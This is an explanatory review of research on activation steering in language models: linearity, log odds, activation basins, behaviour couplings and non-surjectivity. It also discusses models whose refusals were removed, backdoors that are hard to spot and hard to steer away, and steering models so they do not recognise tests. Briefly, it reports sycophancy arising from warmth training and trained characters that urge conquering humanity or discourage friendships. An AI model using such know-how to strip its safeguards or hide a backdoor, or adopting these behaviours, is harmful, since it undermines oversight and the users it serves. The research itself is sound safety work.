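Steering can also remove a model's refusals. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have names indicating that their refusals have been removed. Individuals upload most of these models, and all of them have altered weights, so a backdoor added at the same time would be hard to spot. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

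In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They began with Anthropic's published detection method, which uses six questions to build a probe for when a model is about to misbehave. Steering along the probe's direction did no better than steering along random directions. No single steering vector switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

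A probe that helps detect a backdoor therefore may not help control it. Similarly, risk-taking vectors built from descriptions changed models' self-reports but not their gameplay. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better for controlling it. That could help a laboratory that plants backdoors for research, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, as Izawa and colleagues found with personas. This matters when removing a backdoor, because steering that ruins the model's writing could also stop the hidden behaviour and look like a success.

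## How far behaviour can be mapped as a space

Steering encourages people to think of behaviour as a space in which a model can move around. A developer adds a vector to move a tutor toward hinting, increases α to move it further, and adds a second vector to make it more cheerful as well. For this picture to be accurate, four things have to be true:

- **Places:** each behaviour corresponds to a region of activation space.
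- **Degree:** moving further in a behaviour's direction produces more of that behaviour.
- **Combination:** adding two directions produces both behaviours and nothing else.
- **Reachability:** the model could also get to the same positions by reading ordinary text.

Olah calls degree "intensity as scaling" and combination "composition as addition". Experiments from 2026 support places and degree over limited ranges, but they also include clear failures of degree and combination. A proof rules out the exact form of reachability.

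### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steers a language model toward one of four tasks and not the others, depending on the vector's strength, α. One task is to answer with negative sentiment, for example when a user asks for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. If α controlled only the intensity of a behaviour, raising it would make these answers more negative but would not switch the model to another task.

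In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer the model toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task instead of making it do the first two at once, so adding vectors does not always combine their behaviours.

Simple arithmetic shows how a network could behave like this. Many of the units inside a layer compute something close to max(0, x), which is x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Let x be the distance an activation has moved along a vector. The sum

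max(0, x − 1) − 2 max(0, x − 2) + max(0, x − 3)

is 0 up to x = 1, rises to 1 at x = 2, and is 0 again from x = 3 onward. A behaviour that depends on this sum appears only at medium strength, and a similar sum could produce a different behaviour around x = 5. For combination, let y be the distance moved along a second vector. The unit max(0, x + y − 1.5) gives 0 when either distance is 1 and the other is 0, but 0.5 when both are 1. Whatever this unit triggers appears only when both vectors are present. Hewitt's vectors may work differently, but nothing in the design of a transformer prevents such results.

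One objection to these vectors is that they are unnatural, because gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers until a vector does almost anything, including things the model never does with its own activations. A difference of means at least comes from activations the model produced. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors usually steer better and do less damage. Anyone who relies on the distinction should define "natural" precisely and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist.

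The reply is a good argument against giving difference of means a special status. But a vector can steer well without representing something the model uses, so the success of trained vectors does not show that they are natural. The experiments also show only that vectors trained to produce this result exist. A vector built for one behaviour may seldom act this way. For instance, the effect of Jalal-Kamali's vector for clarifying questions grew steadily with α.

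Hewitt allows that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, but he advises relying on strong evaluations rather than assuming it. He also cites two papers on more ordinary steering, from 2024 and 2026, that found it difficult to steer toward several concepts at once, although both offer ways to improve the results.

### Degree and the S-shaped curve

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that adding more of a steering vector produces more of a behaviour. The paper describes steering as changing the model's belief in a concept, such as a persona, and measures that belief by the probability of answers that fit the concept.

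The account uses log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which are 0 when the probability p is 0.5 and negative when it is lower. Suppose the log odds of a concept are a linear function of the activation, w·h + b. Steering changes h to h + αv, so the log odds become

w·h + b + α(w·v)

The last term is the same for every prompt, so each unit of α adds a fixed amount, a = w·v, to the log odds. Converting the log odds back to a probability gives an S-shaped curve, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds)). The values below use a = 2 and log odds of −4 before steering.

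| α | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.98 |

The first unit of steering raises the probability by 10 percentage points and the second raises it by 38, although both add the same amount to the log odds. The change looks even more sudden if the model always gives its most likely answer. The probability is 0.45 at α = 1.9 and 0.55 at α = 2.1, so the answer switches completely.

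Examples in the prompt add to the log odds as well. With N examples of the behaviour, the full formula is

log odds = aα + b + γN^k

where b now stands for the log odds with no steering and no examples, γ is the weight of the examples, and k is between 0 and 1 because each further example adds less than the one before. If γ = 1 and k = 0.5, the unsteered model in the table needs 16 examples to reach a probability of 0.5, since √16 = 4. Steering at α = 1 reduces this to 4 examples and steering at α = −1 raises it to 36. A model can therefore seem unaffected by a vector with a short prompt and change abruptly with a longer one.

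Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary contrastive activation addition. They asked the model to answer yes or no to whether it would say a given statement, for five personas it seldom adopts, such as a narcissist or someone who believes life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 examples. For each persona, they fitted the formula's four numbers to the results at some steering strengths and used them to predict the results at others. Predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes to reach a probability of 0.5, with a correlation of 0.97.

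This is strong evidence that behaviour can be mapped by degree, but it has important limits. The behaviour increased steadily with steering strength only from −3 to 3 for three of the personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two, and the researchers used only strengths within those ranges. In another model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

They also fitted the formula to averages over many questions, so it can describe the average well and still be wrong about many single answers. Braun and colleagues found that steering often pushes individual answers the wrong way, which would never happen if it added the same amount to the log odds on every question.

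Hewitt's result is compatible with that of Bigelow and colleagues, who studied one concept at a time over a short range. Hewitt trained a vector to produce different behaviours at different lengths. Moving further along a direction can steadily increase one behaviour at first and then produce a different one.

### Basins in activation space

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* gives evidence for places in activation space. It describes basins, which are regions where the model's layers treat neighbouring activations much alike. To find them, the researchers move an activation around a circle, which keeps its length constant, pass each point through several layers, and measure how far the output moves for each small turn. A disturbance has little effect where the output moves little, but large movements show a barrier, where the layers push neighbouring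 points apart.

Pairs of activations from real text usually had a barrier between them. Artificial activations with the same averages and spread as real ones mostly shared a single basin. In three models, barrier height alone distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with scores of 0.94 to nearly 1, where 0.5 is chance.

Some basins correspond to recognisable behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers moved along the refusal direction and often found two basins, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from helpful answers. They asked the model why the sky is blue and pushed only the first token of its answer into the refusal basin. The model refused, and its later tokens fell in refusal basins without further steering. The text it had generated seems to have kept it there, as in Zhu and Zhu's experiments with steering a single token.

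In the largest test, the researchers built difference-of-means vectors from Wikipedia text in English, Chinese and Greek at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each language had its own basin, and the English one was by far the largest. If steering works by moving an activation from one basin to another, it should fail when the push is too short to leave the English basin or so long that it overshoots the Chinese one.

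They therefore chose a separate strength for each token.

1. Find the basin that contains the token's activation.
2. Move along the vector from English to Chinese and look for the lowest point of another basin, where a small turn changes the output least.
3. Set the strength so that the activation lands there, up to a maximum.
4. If the only other basin lies in the opposite direction, do not steer, because the text is probably Chinese already. If there is no other basin in either direction, use the best fixed strength.

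The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was in Chinese or another language. The rest were tokens such as punctuation, which belong to no particular language. Each test used 10,000 tokens of English text.

| Strength | Wikipedia, Chinese | Wikipedia, other | Web text, Chinese | Web text, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vector's original length | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
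| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Chosen to land in a basin | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token, chosen from the results | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for a basin beats the best fixed strength on both Wikipedia and general web text, which is direct evidence that the basins matter for steering. But most of the improvement over the original vector comes from tuning a single strength. Aiming for a basin raises the share of Chinese tokens by only 1 further percentage point on Wikipedia text. It adds 3 points on web text, probably because the researchers had tuned the fixed strength on Wikipedia. A developer would have to weigh these gains against the extra computation needed to probe several layers at many points for every token.

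These basins are much smaller than behaviours, because barriers appear even between randomly chosen activations from real text. A mode such as hinting would therefore cover a very large number of basins. A basin's position also depends on the context, unlike that of a place on an ordinary map. The researchers found a refusal basin by starting from a particular token and moving in the refusal direction, and they had to repeat this at the next token. So a steering vector gives a direction from the current activation, not a fixed destination.

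More than one direction may produce the same behaviour. In 2024 the LessWrong author jacob g w reported finding several steering vectors that triggered very similar behaviour in the same model.

Basins could also explain why steering has little effect at first and then a large one. Bigelow and colleagues instead explain this by a steady change in log odds. Under their explanation, the log odds should rise by the same amount with each unit of steering strength α, even while the probability is still close to zero. If the activation is inside a basin, the later layers should undo much of the push at low strengths, so the log odds should barely change until the activation crosses the barrier. Plotting log odds against α for a single prompt would help to separate the two explanations, whereas averaging over many prompts could hide a sharp jump that occurs at a different strength in each one.

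### Behaviours that move together

With a good map of behaviours, a developer could change one without changing the others. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, show that changing one behaviour can still change another even when the two have separate directions.

Hahm and colleagues created the problem deliberately by writing documents about three invented characters, each with two unrelated behaviours, and training Qwen3.5-9B on them mixed with ordinary web text. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. After training, the model still showed almost none of the behaviours in its answers. They then built an ordinary difference-of-means vector for one behaviour of each character and checked whether steering with it produced the character's other behaviour.

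| Character | Behaviour steered | Other behaviour | How often the other appeared | After removing its direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The last column shows a test of the simplest explanation, that the two directions overlap. Hahm and colleagues also built a vector for the second behaviour and projected it out of the vector for the first. Steering still produced the intended behaviour in every answer, and the unintended one remained common. The same steering had no such side effect in a model that had not been given the documents.

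Two directions can be perpendicular at one layer and still affect each other later. Suppose the first number in an activation represents rubber-duck explanations and the second represents discouraging friendships. Adding the vector (1, 0) changes only the first number. If the next layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), the second number changes too, and projection at the earlier layer can't prevent this. This fits the earlier finding that the similarity between two vectors is a poor predictor of their side effects.

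The figures in the table are the highest across many layers and strengths, and at most settings the second behaviour was rare or absent. Each figure also seems to be based on ten questions, so a 10-point difference is one answer. The side effect is too large to be chance, but we can't tell from the table whether removing the overlap helped slightly or not at all.

It is also unclear how common such couplings are in models not trained to have them. Hahm and colleagues mention one natural example, in which training a model to be warmer also made it more sycophantic. Their own documents made up a far larger share of the training text than any single character would in normal training.

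A coupling between behaviours can be hard to trace. In one experiment, some training documents linked Ducky's rubber-duck style to discouraging friendships, and others linked discouraging friendships to recommending whisky, but none linked the style to whisky. After further training on the rubber-duck style alone, the model recommended whisky in 64% of its answers to questions that gave it the chance. The experiment used fine-tuning, not steering, but a steering vector might have the same effect.

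Conversely, behaviours that share a name can have separate directions. Kocielnik and colleagues found this for what a model says about risk and what it does, both of which people would call "risk-taking". The names people give behaviours, whether the same or different, are therefore an unreliable guide to which behaviours will change together.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost never produces activations that exactly match those from a prompt. "Non-surjective" means that some activations do not correspond to any prompt.

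Part of the argument is that prompts can produce almost none of the possible activations. A model has a fixed list of tokens, so its possible prompts can be listed one by one, and each produces one activation at a given token and layer. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^50 prompts of just ten tokens. But activations are lists of real numbers, and no prompt produces almost any of the possible lists. A steering vector chosen at random therefore has zero probability of moving one natural activation exactly onto another.

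Real steering vectors are not random, because they come from the same model's activations. The proof deals with this in three steps.

1. Take a steered prompt and any other prompt, and write the squared distance between their activations as a function of the model's weights. The two activations match only where this function is zero.
2. The function is smooth in a strong sense that mathematicians call real-analytic. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights so thin that random weights have no chance of falling in it.
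3. Find one set of weights for which the distance is not zero. This rules out "zero everywhere", so the chance of a match is zero.

The result applies to difference-of-means vectors built from at least two texts on each side. It also holds for trained models, because ordinary training from random weights keeps the probability of an exact match at zero. Someone could still design a vector that forces a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

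Steered activations may still be close to natural ones. The fractions between 0 and 1 can also be listed one by one, so a random number in that range is almost surely not a fraction, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close a prompt can come. The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so exact matches are possible in principle. Exact reachability is a very strict requirement that even the average of two ordinary activations would probably fail, as would most points on the curves used for manifold steering.

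Their experiments provide limited evidence about distance. In three models with about 1 billion parameters or fewer, they tried to recover prompts from activations by testing every token at each position. This worked for unsteered activations but failed at the first token for steered ones. The closest match to a steered activation was usually the original prompt, which produces the unsteered behaviour, so the nearest natural state the search found was usually not the nearest in behaviour. The search covered only prompts of the same length, so a longer one might have come closer.

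Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts, with up to 64 examples before the question. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often answered requests that it normally refuses, as it did when they steered it against refusal. But its activations had moved further from the steered ones. The researchers conclude that examples and steering produce similar behaviour through different internal mechanisms. This is plausible, but a long prompt also changes activations in ways unrelated to refusal, which adds to the total distance. Comparing how far each method moved the activations along the refusal direction would have been a better test.

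Different activations can lead to the same text, so the proof does not rule out that a prompt could produce the same behaviour as steering. In SteerScope and AxBench, prompts produced many of the same concepts that steering did. The proof also does not contradict Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which describes how often a model gives certain answers, not which activations lead to them.

The proof means that bad behaviour under steering does not show that a user could get the same behaviour with text alone, although researchers sometimes infer this. Only a test with prompts can show whether a user could. The same caution applies when testers steer a model so that it does not recognise a test. Its behaviour in that state is useful evidence, but the model would not enter exactly that state in ordinary use.

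### A local map

Behaviour can be mapped as a space only locally. A developer can treat a vector as a direction and α as a distance where measurements support it, but only at strengths that someone has tested. The scope must also be as narrow as the one Lee, Canby and colleagues propose for tests of the linear representation hypothesis.

For a hinting tutor, it is easy to check whether behaviour changes steadily with steering strength α. Suppose the tutor gives hints in 12% of replies without steering and in 50% at α = 2. These are log odds of about −2 and 0. If the log odds rise steadily, they will be −1 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 3, which means hints in 27% and 73% of replies. If the measured rates are close to these, the developer can set intermediate strengths with some confidence. If hints peak at α = 2.5 and then give way to full answers, the map is valid only up to that strength.

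Log odds can also be used to test whether the effects of two vectors add. Suppose the hinting vector alone raises the rate of hints from 12% to 50%, and a second vector, meant to shorten replies, alone raises it to 27%. If their effects add in log odds, using both should give 73%. A result of 40% would show that the vectors interfere, even if they are nearly perpendicular. The developer would need to check reply length in the same way, and to test for changes in behaviours that neither vector is meant to affect.

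The map also describes only the version of the model that was measured. When Hahm and colleagues trained a model on documents, its answers showed almost no visible change, but an ordinary steering vector had a different effect on it. A developer who updates a model should repeat the measurements, even if its unsteered replies look the same.
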